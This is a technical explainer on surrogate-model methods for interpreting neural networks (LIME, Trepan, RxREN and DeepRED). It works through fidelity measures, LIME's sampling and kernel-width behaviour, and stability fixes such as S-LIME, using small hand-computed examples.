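# Explaining neural networks with simpler models: LIME, Trepan, RxREN and DeepRED

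## What is a surrogate model, and why copy a network into a simpler one?

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. The complex model is often a neural network, whose outputs depend on many numbers adjusted during training. Such a network can sort loan applications accurately, but its owners cannot work out from those numbers why a particular application was refused. They can read the surrogate instead. LIME (2016) explains a single prediction with a short linear formula. Trepan (1996) produces a decision tree for the whole network, and RxREN (2012) and DeepRED (2016) produce sets of if-then rules.

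Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, asked for a description of the network that is "comprehensible yet closely approximates the network's predictive behavior". These two demands conflict because a description short enough to read usually leaves out some of what the network does. Much of the research concerns how much it leaves out and whether the reader can tell.

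### Inside a trained network

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a class. For example, it might take a patient's sex, cholesterol and ECG result and return "disease" or "okay". A training algorithm builds the function from examples labeled with the right answers, and its makers then test it on examples they held back from training.

A feed-forward network computes its answer in layers of small units. Each unit holds one number, its activation value. In the input layer these numbers are simply the features of the case. Every unit further on multiplies each activation it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (the bias), and passes the sum through a squashing function. A common choice is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

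net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

The layers between input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one hidden layer is deep. A decision procedure turns the output activations into a class, for instance by assigning class 1 when the output unit's activation is above 0.5.

A very small case shows how this works. Take three yes/no conditions, a, b and c, and write 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that does not. The network outputs 1 when at least two of the three hold. There are eight possible inputs:

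| a | b | c | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A single unit can compute this function if each input has a weight of 10 and the bias is −15, and anyone can read the rule from those weights. With one condition true, the net input is −5 and the activation is about 0.007. With two true, the net input is +5 and the activation is about 0.993.

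Hidden units spoil this quickly. Suppose that each unit switches to 1 when its sum is above 0 and otherwise stays at 0, and build the network from two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

- h₁ is on when a + b − 1.5 > 0
- h₂ is on when −a − b − 2c + 2.5 > 0
- the output is 1 when h₁ − h₂ + 0.5 > 0

The network gives exactly the outputs in the table for all eight rows, but its weights look like those of some other function. Condition c has no effect on h₁ and a negative weight into h₂, while a and b raise one hidden unit and lower the other. A reader glancing at the eleven numbers would not see that the three conditions count equally.

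Real networks are harder to interpret, for reasons that Craven sets out. A typical network in 1996 already had hundreds or thousands of weights and biases. Together they can encode relationships in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, so a person can't state any feature's effect on its own. (Condition b, for example, affects the output only when exactly one of a and c holds.) A concept that means something to a doctor may also be spread across many hidden units, each of which helps represent several other concepts. A complete record of the activation values for one patient therefore shows how the network calculated its output, but doesn't provide a reason to give the patient.

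### Three readable forms

The surrogates that matter most take one of three shapes, and the two-of-three function fits into each of them.

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, usually with a constant. The best linear fit to the eight rows is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c. The equal weights show that the conditions count equally, but the model's values (−0.25, 0.25, 0.75 and 1.25 for zero to three true conditions) only approximate the network's zeros and ones.

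A *decision tree* tests one condition at a time and sends the case down a branch based on the result, until the case reaches a leaf labeled with a class. In the example, the tree tests a and then b. It gives 1 if both hold and 0 if neither holds. If only one holds, it tests c. The full tree has five tests and six leaves.

An *if-then rule set* lists conditions that lead to a class: IF a = 1 AND b = 1 THEN 1; IF a = 1 AND c = 1 THEN 1; IF b = 1 AND c = 1 THEN 1; ELSE 0. Each condition is a term, so this set has six terms. In the thesis that introduced DeepRED, Zilke describes how to convert any tree into rules. Each leaf becomes one rule, and the tests on the path from the root to that leaf become the rule's terms. Converting the tree above this way gives six rules and sixteen terms for the same function, so this method does not always give the shortest rule set.

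Some trees and rules also allow an m-of-n test, which a case passes when at least m of n listed conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik build Trepan's trees from such tests in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996). An m-of-n test reduces the whole example to one question, "at least 2 of a, b, c?".

Researchers usually measure readability by the number of terms or tests, because these are easy to count. Zilke does too, but concedes that there are good objections to this measure. A person may well find one m-of-n test harder to follow than two plain ones.

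In principle, a network with discrete inputs doesn't have to be approximated. Craven points out that it has finitely many possible inputs, so a finite set of rules can describe it exactly. But it is hard to find that set and keep it short. A rule can require a condition to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out, so n conditions give 3ⁿ candidate rules. That is 27 for the three conditions in the example and about 206 trillion for thirty conditions.

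### Whole network or single prediction

A global surrogate is meant to hold for all inputs of the kind the network was trained on, and a local surrogate only near one chosen input. For example, if c is true for the chosen input and will stay true, the two-of-three network reduces to "a or b". That formula is correct on all four rows where c = 1 but wrong on two of the four where c = 0.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue for local surrogates in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. A network may be too complicated for any readable model to copy as a whole, yet behave simply near one input. They add that features which matter overall may not matter near a particular input, and vice versa, so a good local surrogate doesn't show how the network behaves elsewhere. They also hold that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true if the surrogate matches the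 network on every input, but the surrogates people actually obtain are only right on average. For example, the surrogate "output whatever a is" matches the two-of-three network on six of the eight inputs, but gives a wrong explanation for the input (0, 1, 1).

### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the network's on stated inputs. Accuracy is how often a model's outputs match the true answers. Craven and Shavlik measure both on the same held-out test examples, and the only difference lies in what they compare the tree with. For class labels, with f for the network, g for the surrogate and N test inputs, the formula is

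fidelity = (number of inputs xᵢ with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / N

A surrogate's accuracy can be higher or lower than its fidelity. Suppose the correct output in the example is a, but the network has learned two-of-three by mistake. The network is then 75% accurate. The surrogate "output whatever a is" has 100% accuracy and 75% fidelity, so it predicts the correct output better than the network does but describes the network poorly. A perfect copy of the network would have 100% fidelity but only 75% accuracy, because it would repeat the network's two mistakes. Someone looking for those mistakes needs a surrogate that repeats them.

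Where the network's output is a number, such as the probability of a class, a common measure is R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ(f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ(f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the network's average output over the same inputs. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate no better than a constant scores 0. The linear formula for two-of-three is off by 0.25 on each of the eight rows, so its squared errors add up to 0.5. The squared differences between the network's outputs and their mean of 0.5 add up to 2, so R² is 0.75. Yet rounding the formula's values to 0 or 1 at 0.5 gives 100% label agreement. A fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure and which inputs produced it.

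Neither formula depends on how the network works internally. The single unit with three weights of 10 and the version with two hidden units compute their labels differently, but they produce the same eight labels, so any surrogate has the same label agreement with both. Matching outputs therefore does not establish faithfulness, the stronger property that an explanation describes what actually drives the network's output.

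### Why not train the readable model directly?

A decision tree can be trained directly on the original data, without a network. Craven argues for starting with a network because no learning method is best for every problem, and networks predict better than trees on some. On one of Craven and Shavlik's data sets, which holds 303 heart-disease cases, their networks classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, compared with 71.0% for C4.5, a standard tree-learning algorithm. The trees that Trepan copied from the networks reached 81.8%, so they kept most of the networks' advantage on this data set.

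Besides accuracy, a motive for copying a network is the need to check it, often when it is already in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical data set in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A network that exploited the ID would have passed its accuracy test and failed on new patients. An explanation that listed the ID among the reasons for a prediction would have exposed the fault. Zilke adds a legal motive, since financial regulators require banks to validate their risk models.

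However, Vidal and Ferry (2026) stress in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that for many prediction tasks, several quite different models perform almost equally well. If one of them is readable, its owner can use it directly, without a surrogate whose fidelity has to be checked. They count surrogates among the common forms of after-the-fact explanation. They think such explanations matter most where a readable model is not feasible, but warn that they can mislead or change from one run to the next. A surrogate seems worth its risks mainly when the readable alternative predicts clearly worse, or when somebody needs to audit the network itself.

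### From the outside or from the inside

Researchers began to extract rules from small networks in the late 1980s. One of the earliest methods, by Saito and Nakano in 1988, searched through short combinations of conditions and tested each one by setting the inputs and observing the output. Other groups wrote rules for individual units inside the network. For example, Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* matched a network's weights against templates that stood for particular symbolic expressions.

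*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) classifies rule-extraction methods by five criteria. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists these as the language of the rules, the translucency of the network to the method, the quality of the rules, the computation required and the portability to other architectures. Later authors mostly use translucency, which divides the methods into three kinds. A *pedagogical* method uses only the network's inputs and outputs. A *decompositional* method uses the hidden units or weights, and typically derives rules for individual units before merging them. An *eclectic* method combines the two. Craven's thesis calls pedagogical methods "global" and methods that work unit by unit "local".

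Most of the early work dealt with networks that had one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended the decompositional approach to deep networks. In the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues sought a method that would explain single predictions from any classifier. Trepan could already work on any classifier because, as Craven and Shavlik had noted, it needs only a model's answers to queries, so the main change was to explain single predictions instead of the whole model.

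| Method | Readable form | Scope | What it takes from the network | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | short linear formula | local | inputs and outputs | pedagogical |
| Trepan | decision tree with m-of-n tests | global | inputs and outputs | pedagogical |
| RxREN | if-then rules | global | inputs and outputs, with some inputs set to zero | pedagogical |
| DeepRED | if-then rules | global | activation values in every hidden layer | decompositional |

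*Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) applies the same labels to Trepan and DeepRED. LIME came two decades after the taxonomy and produces weights instead of rules, but it fits the definition of a pedagogical method because it treats the network as a black box.

A pedagogical method can run on a network that its owner offers only as an online service, where outsiders can send queries and see only the outputs. DeepRED cannot run on such a network because it needs access to the hidden layers. But Zilke and colleagues argue that a decompositional method can bring out intermediate features that the network has formed in those layers, which a method limited to inputs and outputs cannot use.

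RxREN was presented as a pedagogical method, and Zilke classifies it as one too, although it removes input neurons from the network, which seems to require access to the network's internals. In Zilke's description, the algorithm tests whether an input can be removed by setting it to zero, running the training examples through the network and noting which classifications change. An input neuron set to zero adds nothing to any sum in the next layer, whatever its weights are. The label is therefore fair, because someone with no access to the weights could get the same result by feeding in zeros.

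## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It makes a few thousand altered copies of one input, runs them through the network and fits a short linear formula to the outputs. Copies that more closely resemble the original count more in the fit. The formula is a local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. For a text classifier, the result might be a list of six words, each with a number for how much it raised or lowered the probability of a class.

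### Describing the input in on/off features

Networks often take inputs that mean little to a reader. A text classifier may work on word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words), and an image classifier receives three color values for every pixel. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe each input in two ways. The network receives x, while the explanation uses x′, a list of ones and zeros called the interpretable representation.

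For text, each entry of x′ is 1 if a particular word is present and 0 if it is absent. For images, each entry stands for a superpixel, which is a connected patch of similar pixels. The entry is 1 if the patch is left unchanged and 0 if it is turned gray.

LIME only switches features off, so a word missing from a document can't appear in the explanation, even if adding it would have changed the network's answer. According to the documentation of the public *lime package*, switching a word off removes every occurrence of it by default. Users whose classifier depends on word order can treat each position as a separate feature instead.

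### Drawing and weighting the perturbations

To make a perturbation, LIME picks at random how many of the active features to keep, and then which ones. This gives a new list of ones and zeros, z′. LIME converts z′ back into an ordinary input z and records the network's output f(z).

The team's blog post *LIME* (April 2016) perturbs the sentence "I hate this movie" by removing words, which gives variants such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". A network that works on embeddings embeds each shortened sentence as usual, and the explanation still refers to words.

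Each perturbation then receives a weight that depends on its distance from the original:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. The 2016 paper suggests cosine distance for text and Euclidean distance for images. For the four-word sentence, the cosine distance from the original is 0.13 after removing one word, 0.29 after removing two and 0.5 after removing three. With σ = 0.25, the weights are about 0.75, 0.25 and 0.02, so the fit depends mostly on sentences with one or two words removed. A larger σ would make the weights more equal.

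Most of LIME's running time goes to querying the network. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 perturbations to explain a prediction by a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction by Inception, Google's image network, took about ten minutes.

### Fitting a short formula

The explanation is the solution to a minimization problem:

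ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ξ(x) is the explanation for input x.
- f is the network's output for one class, usually a probability. With several classes, LIME explains each one separately.
- G is the family of surrogates allowed, and g is one member of it.
- πₓ is the weighting by distance from x.
- L is the loss, which measures how badly g matches f near x.
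- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the depth of a tree or the number of features in a linear formula.

The framework would accept decision trees or rule lists as surrogates, but Ribeiro and colleagues worked only with linear formulas. Their loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the set Z of perturbations:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The network receives z, while the surrogate g has to reproduce the network's output from only the on/off features z′. In the paper, g(z′) is the sum of the weights of the features that are set to 1. The public software also fits a constant term.

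The penalty Ω is zero when the formula uses at most K features and infinite when it uses more. K is meant to be small enough for a reader to take in the formula, and the simulated experiments used 10. Finding the best K features exactly would mean comparing every possible set, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100. Ribeiro and colleagues instead use a shortcut they call K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. When the penalty is strong enough, all the weights are zero. As it weakens, features enter the formula, typically one at a time. LIME stops when K features have entered, discards their Lasso weights (which the penalty has shrunk) and fits new ones by weighted least squares.

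The public software departs from this procedure by default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, it adds features to the formula one by one. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest weights. In both cases, it then computes the final weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that this penalty makes almost no difference with 5,000 perturbations and ordinary kernel widths.

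The blog post illustrates the weights with a random forest that classified newsgroup messages as "atheism" or "Christianity" with 92.4% accuracy on test data. The forest gave one message a 0.57 probability of atheism, and the explanation listed "Host" with a weight of 0.14 and "NNTP" with 0.12. If the formula holds, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's output did fall to about that level. Both words come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. In the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a similar problem in a support vector machine with 94% accuracy. One of its top words was "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, 99% of them in the atheism class.

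### The version for tables

A word can be deleted, but there is no obvious way to switch off a patient's age. The public software has a separate version for tables, which Garreau and von Luxburg set out in detail. For numerical features, it works as follows:

1. It divides the range of each feature into four bins at the quartiles of a training set, so that each bin holds about a quarter of the examples. Suppose the boundaries for age are 30, 42 and 57. A patient aged 50 falls into the third bin.
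2. For each perturbation, it picks a bin at random for every feature. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at the edges of the bin. The curve's mean and spread come from the training examples in that bin.
3. It sends the drawn values to the network. The surrogate receives only a 1 for each feature that landed in the same bin as the input, and a 0 for each that did not.
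4. It weights the perturbation by exp(−m / 2ν²), where m is the number of features in a different bin and ν is the kernel width. This is the earlier formula with σ² = 2ν².
5. It fits the linear formula to the ones and zeros.

For a categorical feature such as blood type, the software draws values in proportion to how often they occur in the training data and records a 1 when the drawn value matches the input's.

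Each weight therefore applies to a condition such as "42 < age ≤ 57" rather than to age itself. A sampled age of 41 counts as a change just as much as a sampled age of 90. Garreau and von Luxburg show that the explanation depends only on which bins the input's features fall into. Two patients aged 43 and 56 whose other features fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the network's predictions for them are very different. The software also samples each feature independently, so features such as height and weight lose any correlation they had in the training data.

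LIME's explanations are "local" only in a loose sense. With ten numerical features, a perturbation has about a one-in-a-million chance of landing in the input's own bin on all ten, so a sample of 5,000 will almost never include one that does. The default weighting also discounts distant perturbations only mildly. The *lime tabular* code sets ν to 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. (Garreau and von Luxburg give a slightly larger value, the square root of 0.75 times the number of features.) With the code's setting, even a perturbation that differs from the input on every feature has a weight of about 0.41.

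### The two-of-three network

The function from the previous section, which outputs 1 when at least two of the conditions a, b and c hold, is small enough to work through by hand. We will explain the prediction for the input (1, 1, 1). There are only eight on/off combinations, so we can run the network on all of them instead of sampling. We weight them equally, as a very large σ would, and let the explanation use all three features.

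Each condition is on in half of the combinations, independently of the other two. In that situation, the least-squares weight of a condition is simply the network's average output when the condition is on, minus its average output when the condition is off. With a on, the network outputs 1 in three cases out of four. With a off, it outputs 1 in one case out of four. The weight of a is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and b and c get the same. The constant has to make the averages agree. The network's average output is 0.5 and the average of 0.5(a + b + c) is 0.75, so the constant is −0.25. The result is the linear fit from the previous section:

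g = −0.25 + 0.5(a + b + c)

Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for tabular LIME with a very large kernel width also gives weights of 0.5 when each feature has two bins.

When c goes off, the output stays at 1 because a and b still hold, and the same is true of switching off a or b alone. These weights therefore can't be read like those of "Host" and "NNTP", which would imply a drop of 0.5. The weight of 0.5 is an average over all the settings of the other conditions. Condition c decides the answer in half of those settings, but not when a and b both hold, as they do in the input (1, 1, 1).

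The explanation still has some use, and it is better than what someone would learn by testing one condition at a time. They would conclude that none of the three matters, even though switching off any two of them changes the answer. LIME avoids that mistake because it switches off several features at once.

The weights also don't distinguish this input from one where each condition is decisive. If the conditions in (1, 1, 0) are treated like words, LIME can only switch off a and b. The network outputs 1 only if both stay on, and the fit is −0.25 + 0.5a + 0.5b. Conditions a and b have the same weights as before, but now switching off either one flips the answer. The version for tables would also vary c and give the statement "c = 0" a weight of −0.5, meaning that the absence of c counts against the answer 1.

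If LIME is limited to K = 2 features, it has to drop one of three equally important conditions, and which one it drops depends on the random perturbations. The remaining formula, for example 0.5a + 0.5b, accounts for half of the variation in the network's output (R² = 0.5), while the full formula accounts for three quarters. The public software returns R² with each explanation, along with the surrogate's output for the explained input. For the full formula at (1, 1, 1), these would be 0.75 and 1.25. The network's output there is 1, and the difference is a sign that a straight line fits badly.

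### Choosing explanations to represent the whole model

Each LIME explanation covers one prediction. Someone deciding whether to use a network will want to see several explanations, but has time for only a limited number B of them. Ribeiro and colleagues choose which ones to show with a method called submodular pick, which is called SP-LIME when combined with LIME.

It starts by explaining many inputs and putting the absolute weights into a table W, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each feature j then gets an importance score:

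Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

A feature has high importance if it has large weights in many explanations. The value of a set V of explanations, called its coverage, is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of them, counting each feature once.

Suppose there are four film reviews, and every weight is 1 or 0. The explanation for review 1 uses "plot" and "boring". The explanation for review 2 uses "plot", "boring" and "waste", the one for review 3 uses "plot" and "waste", and the one for review 4 uses "actor" and "music". The importance scores are √3 ≈ 1.73 for "plot", √2 ≈ 1.41 each for "boring" and "waste", and 1 each for "actor" and "music". Review 2 has the highest coverage, at 4.56, so it comes first. Reviews 1 and 3 then add nothing, while review 4 adds 2. With B = 2, the reader sees reviews 2 and 4.

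Finding the best set is NP-hard, so at each step the algorithm adds the explanation that raises coverage most. Coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets. This step-by-step method is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The method has two weaknesses. Because W holds absolute values, a word that counts for a class in one document and against it in another is treated as covered after one appearance, so the reader may never see the conflict. The method also requires features that mean the same thing across inputs. This works for words but not for image patches, since the seventh patch of one photograph has no counterpart in another, and Ribeiro and colleagues left images to future work.

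### The simulated tests of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME first with simulated users and then with people. The simulations used classifiers that labeled book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. Each of the two datasets had 2,000 reviews, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. LIME drew 15,000 perturbations per explanation and listed up to ten words.

LIME was compared with three other methods. *Parzen* approximated the classifier with one smooth global model and picked the words that most affected that model's output near the input. *Greedy* repeatedly removed the word that contributed most to the prediction, until the prediction changed or it had removed ten words. *Random* picked ten words at random.

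The first experiment tested whether explanations find the features that a model uses. For most models these are unknown, so the researchers trained two kinds whose features can be read directly, sparse logistic regression and decision trees, and limited them to at most ten features for any one review. They then measured the share of those features that each explanation recovered. LIME recovered over 90% on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. Greedy did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on trees, where changing a single word often has no effect, just as changing a single input often has no effect in the two-of-three network.

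That is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words in a small model, but the test was lenient. Recall does not penalize irrelevant words, so a ten-word explanation of a prediction that used four words could include six wrong ones and still score 100%. The test also ignored the size and sign of the weights. A model with at most ten active features is much simpler than the networks people want explained, and LIME can have difficulty even with simple models. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME struggles to find the locally important variables of a piecewise model, which follows different formulas in different regions.

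Another simulation concerned trust in single predictions. The researchers marked a random 25% of the words as untrustworthy. A prediction counted as untrustworthy if removing those words from the review changed the prediction. The simulated user saw only the explanation. With LIME or Parzen, the user removed the marked words from the linear formula and rejected the prediction if its result changed. With greedy or random, which provide no weights, the user rejected the prediction if any marked word appeared in the explanation.

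The score was F1 on the trustworthy predictions, which combines the share of accepted predictions that deserved trust with the share of deserving predictions that the user accepted. A perfect score is 100. Wizwand's *Trustworthiness evaluation on Books*, a benchmark listing, gives these averages for the book reviews:

| Explanation method | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbors | Random forest | Support vector machine |
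|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 96.6 | 94.5 | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Parzen | 84.0 | 87.6 | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| Greedy | 53.7 | 47.4 | 45.0 | 53.3 |
| Random | 14.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 | 14.7 |

LIME also came first on the DVD reviews. The scores in the two lower rows depend heavily on the rule for rejecting predictions. If a quarter of all words are marked, a random list of ten contains at least one marked word about 94% of the time, so the simulated user rejects nearly every prediction. Parzen is the fairer comparison because its simulated user followed the same rule as LIME's. LIME's lead over Parzen ranges from about 2 points on the random forest to almost 13 on logistic regression.

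In the last simulation, the user had to choose between two classifiers but could not tell from validation accuracy which was better. The researchers added ten artificial words to the reviews. Each word helped predict the class in the training and validation data, where it appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but not in the test data, where it appeared equally often in both. The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5 points.

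The simulated user looked at B explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial word in them, and chose the forest with fewer untrustworthy predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose correctly more often with LIME explanations than with greedy ones, whether the explanations were selected by submodular pick or at random. LIME with submodular pick (SP-LIME) did best, and its advantage over random selection was largest when the user saw only a few explanations. The simulated user recognized every artificial word, but a person looking for a real flaw in the data can't count on recognizing it. Ribeiro and colleagues then ran experiments with human subjects.

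### Limits that the authors stated

Ribeiro and colleagues name two weaknesses of this design. The first is that an interpretable representation may be unable to express what the network responds to. Their example is a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so a list of present or absent patches can't explain the prediction, however well LIME fits its formula. Different features, such as one that switches the color tone on and off, would fix this, but someone has to suspect that the tone matters before they can include it.

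The other weakness is the linear formula. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no short linear formula that describes it faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing the result to the user. The same measure could help choose the kind of surrogate, for instance a small tree when a linear formula fits badly. They did not try this, saying that linear explanations had worked well in their experiments. For two-of-three, a tree would reproduce all eight outputs.

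They also did not settle how many perturbations an explanation needs, and they believed the distance weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Later researchers have been less confident. *Regional Explanations* lists three problems: results vary between runs, the kernel width is hard to set when there are many features, and the sampling ignores how features depend on each other. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys modified versions of LIME and classifies them by the part of the method they change and the problem they address.

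## What do LIME's weights measure, and why do they change?

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same prediction give slightly different weights. With more perturbations the weights settle down, and Garreau and von Luxburg derived the values they settle on in the version of LIME for tables. Their formula covers any network with bounded outputs, provided that LIME keeps every feature and fits the surrogate by weighted least squares. Rearranged, it gives the weight of feature j as

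βⱼ = A(feature j in the input's bin) − A(feature j in another bin)

Here A is the network's average output over the perturbations of that kind, with closer perturbations counting more. The other features vary at random in both averages, so a LIME weight compares two large groups of perturbed inputs. In simple cases the weight is related to the network's slope at the input and to the effect of changing feature j alone, but it is not the same as either.

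### Linear networks and the choice of bins

If the network is linear, with slope λⱼ for feature j, the other features cancel out and the weight becomes

βⱼ = λⱼ × (mean of feature j in the input's bin − average of its means in the other bins)

The weight is proportional to the slope, so LIME does detect what a linear network uses. But the second factor depends on the bins and can mislead. Suppose the feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the slope is 1. LIME's four default bins then have means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. An input at 1 falls in the third bin, so the feature's weight is 2.5 − (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = 3.33. An input at −1 falls in the second bin, so the feature's weight is −3.33. Raising the feature raises the output equally at both inputs. The second weight is negative only because outputs in that bin are lower than the average in the other bins.

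With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. Both inputs now fall in the middle bin. The other four means average 0, so the weight is 0 however steep the slope is. Garreau and von Luxburg showed this effect using a linear model with ten features. Changing from four bins to five moved all the weights close to zero, although the model and the input stayed the same.

In the default software, the kernel width doesn't affect the weights for a linear network. It did affect them in the simplified version of LIME that Garreau and von Luxburg analyzed earlier, in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). That version measures the distance between the actual feature values instead of counting changed bins. For the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, it gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1 at a kernel width of 1, even though the two slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, only the second weight disappeared.

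The earlier paper also shows that, even for a linear network, the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs from the network's, and drawing more perturbations does not remove the difference. The default version has a similar problem because it uses the same formula for every input in a bin. If the feature above is the network's only input, the surrogate's output is 2.5 for every input between 0 and 5, while the network's output ranges from 0 to 5.

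The analysis also showed that if the network ignores a feature, the feature's weight tends to zero, even if the network is non-linear. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a model of wine quality that did not use the last six features, and the weights of those features were zero apart from sampling noise. A weight well above the noise is therefore good evidence that the network uses the feature, but a weight of zero is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, as the example with five bins shows.

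### An artefact in the explanation of a tree

Decision trees are easy to read, so they are useful for checking whether an explanation is sensible. One simple tree outputs 1 when x₁ > 5 and x₂ > 5, and 0 otherwise. Both features are again spread evenly from −10 to 10, and each is divided into four bins.

At the input (8, −8) the output is 0, and changing x₁ alone can't alter it because x₂ is too low. But LIME varies x₂ as well. If all perturbations count equally, the output averages 0.25 when x₁ stays in its top bin, because x₂ lands in its own top bin a quarter of the time, and is always 0 when x₁ moves to another bin. LIME therefore gives "x₁ > 5" a weight of 0.25.

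The default kernel makes little difference. It lowers the weight at (8, −8) to about 0.22, compared with 0.34 at (8, 8), where the tree outputs 1 and x₁ does matter. The kernel measures distance by the number of changed bins, so (8, −8) is one step from the region where the output is 1.

Garreau and von Luxburg found the same effect in a tree trained on a function with a single bump. For inputs far from the bump, LIME still gave the first feature a large weight if its value matched the bump's. They regard this as undesirable, but expect it to be less visible with many features, where such matches are rarer. They suggest that a distance based on the actual feature values might reduce the effect.

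### The kernel width in the two-of-three network

For non-linear networks, the kernel width matters even in the default software. The two-of-three network with input (1, 1, 1) shows why. If each switched-off condition multiplies a perturbation's weight by q, a narrow kernel corresponds to a small q, and q = 1 gives all eight combinations equal weight.

Weighting the combinations in this way has the same effect as drawing them at random with each condition off with probability q/(1 + q). Condition a changes the output only when exactly one of b and c holds. Its LIME weight is the probability of that event:

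β = 2 × 1/(1 + q) × q/(1 + q) = 2q/(1 + q)²

By symmetry, b and c have the same weight.

| q | Chance that a given condition is off | Weight of each condition | Surrogate's output at (1, 1, 1) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.44 | 1.19 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.17 | 1.02 | 0.30 |

The default width for three tabular features gives q ≈ 0.74 and a weight of 0.49. The weight approaches 0 as q does, because switching off one condition at (1, 1, 1) does not change the model's output.

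Each of these weights is exactly correct for its own mixture of perturbations, but nothing in the network determines how often b and c should be off, so no single weight is the right one. The quality of the fit doesn't determine which to choose either, because as the kernel narrows, the surrogate's output at the input gets closer to the network's output of 1, but R² falls.

The kernel width can even reverse a weight's sign. Suppose the network outputs 1 when *exactly* two conditions hold. At (1, 1, 1), each condition's weight is 0.25 for q = 1, zero for q = 0.5 and −0.66 for q = 0.1. Close to the input, switching off a changes the output from 0 to 1, so a's weight is negative when the kernel is narrow. Over all eight combinations, the output is 1 more often with a than without it, so the weight is positive when all combinations count equally. Garreau and von Luxburg saw such a sign change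 when they varied the width for a model trained on the wine data. Because all the weights vanish when the kernel is very narrow, they recommend a fairly large width and consider the default satisfactory.

### Random sampling

Two explanations of similar predictions may disagree because of the random sample, the kernel width or a small difference between the inputs. Changing the kernel width changes what the weights measure, but variation between runs due to random sampling carries no information about the network.

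Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, measured this variation on a breast cancer data set. They explained one prediction of a random forest 100 times, each time using 1,000 perturbations and listing five features. Only three features appeared in every list, and their order changed. This is partly because of how LIME selects features. When two candidates are almost equally useful, a little noise determines which one enters the formula, and that affects which feature enters next.

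S-LIME adds a statistical test to each selection. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the correlations of the two leading candidates with what the formula has not yet accounted for. S-LIME accepts the leader only if

ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α √(2s²/n)

where n is the number of perturbations, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single perturbation, and Z_α sets the confidence level (1.645 for 95%). The factor of 2 is there because a repeated run would have noise of its own. If the test fails with a p-value of p, S-LIME raises the number of perturbations to about n(Z_α/Z_p)² and starts again. With p = 0.2 at the 95% level, 1,000 perturbations would become about 3,800.

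However, more perturbations can't break a true tie, such as the one that arises when LIME may list only two conditions for the two-of-three network. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge such cases and cap the number of perturbations. It would be more informative to show the user that the features are tied.

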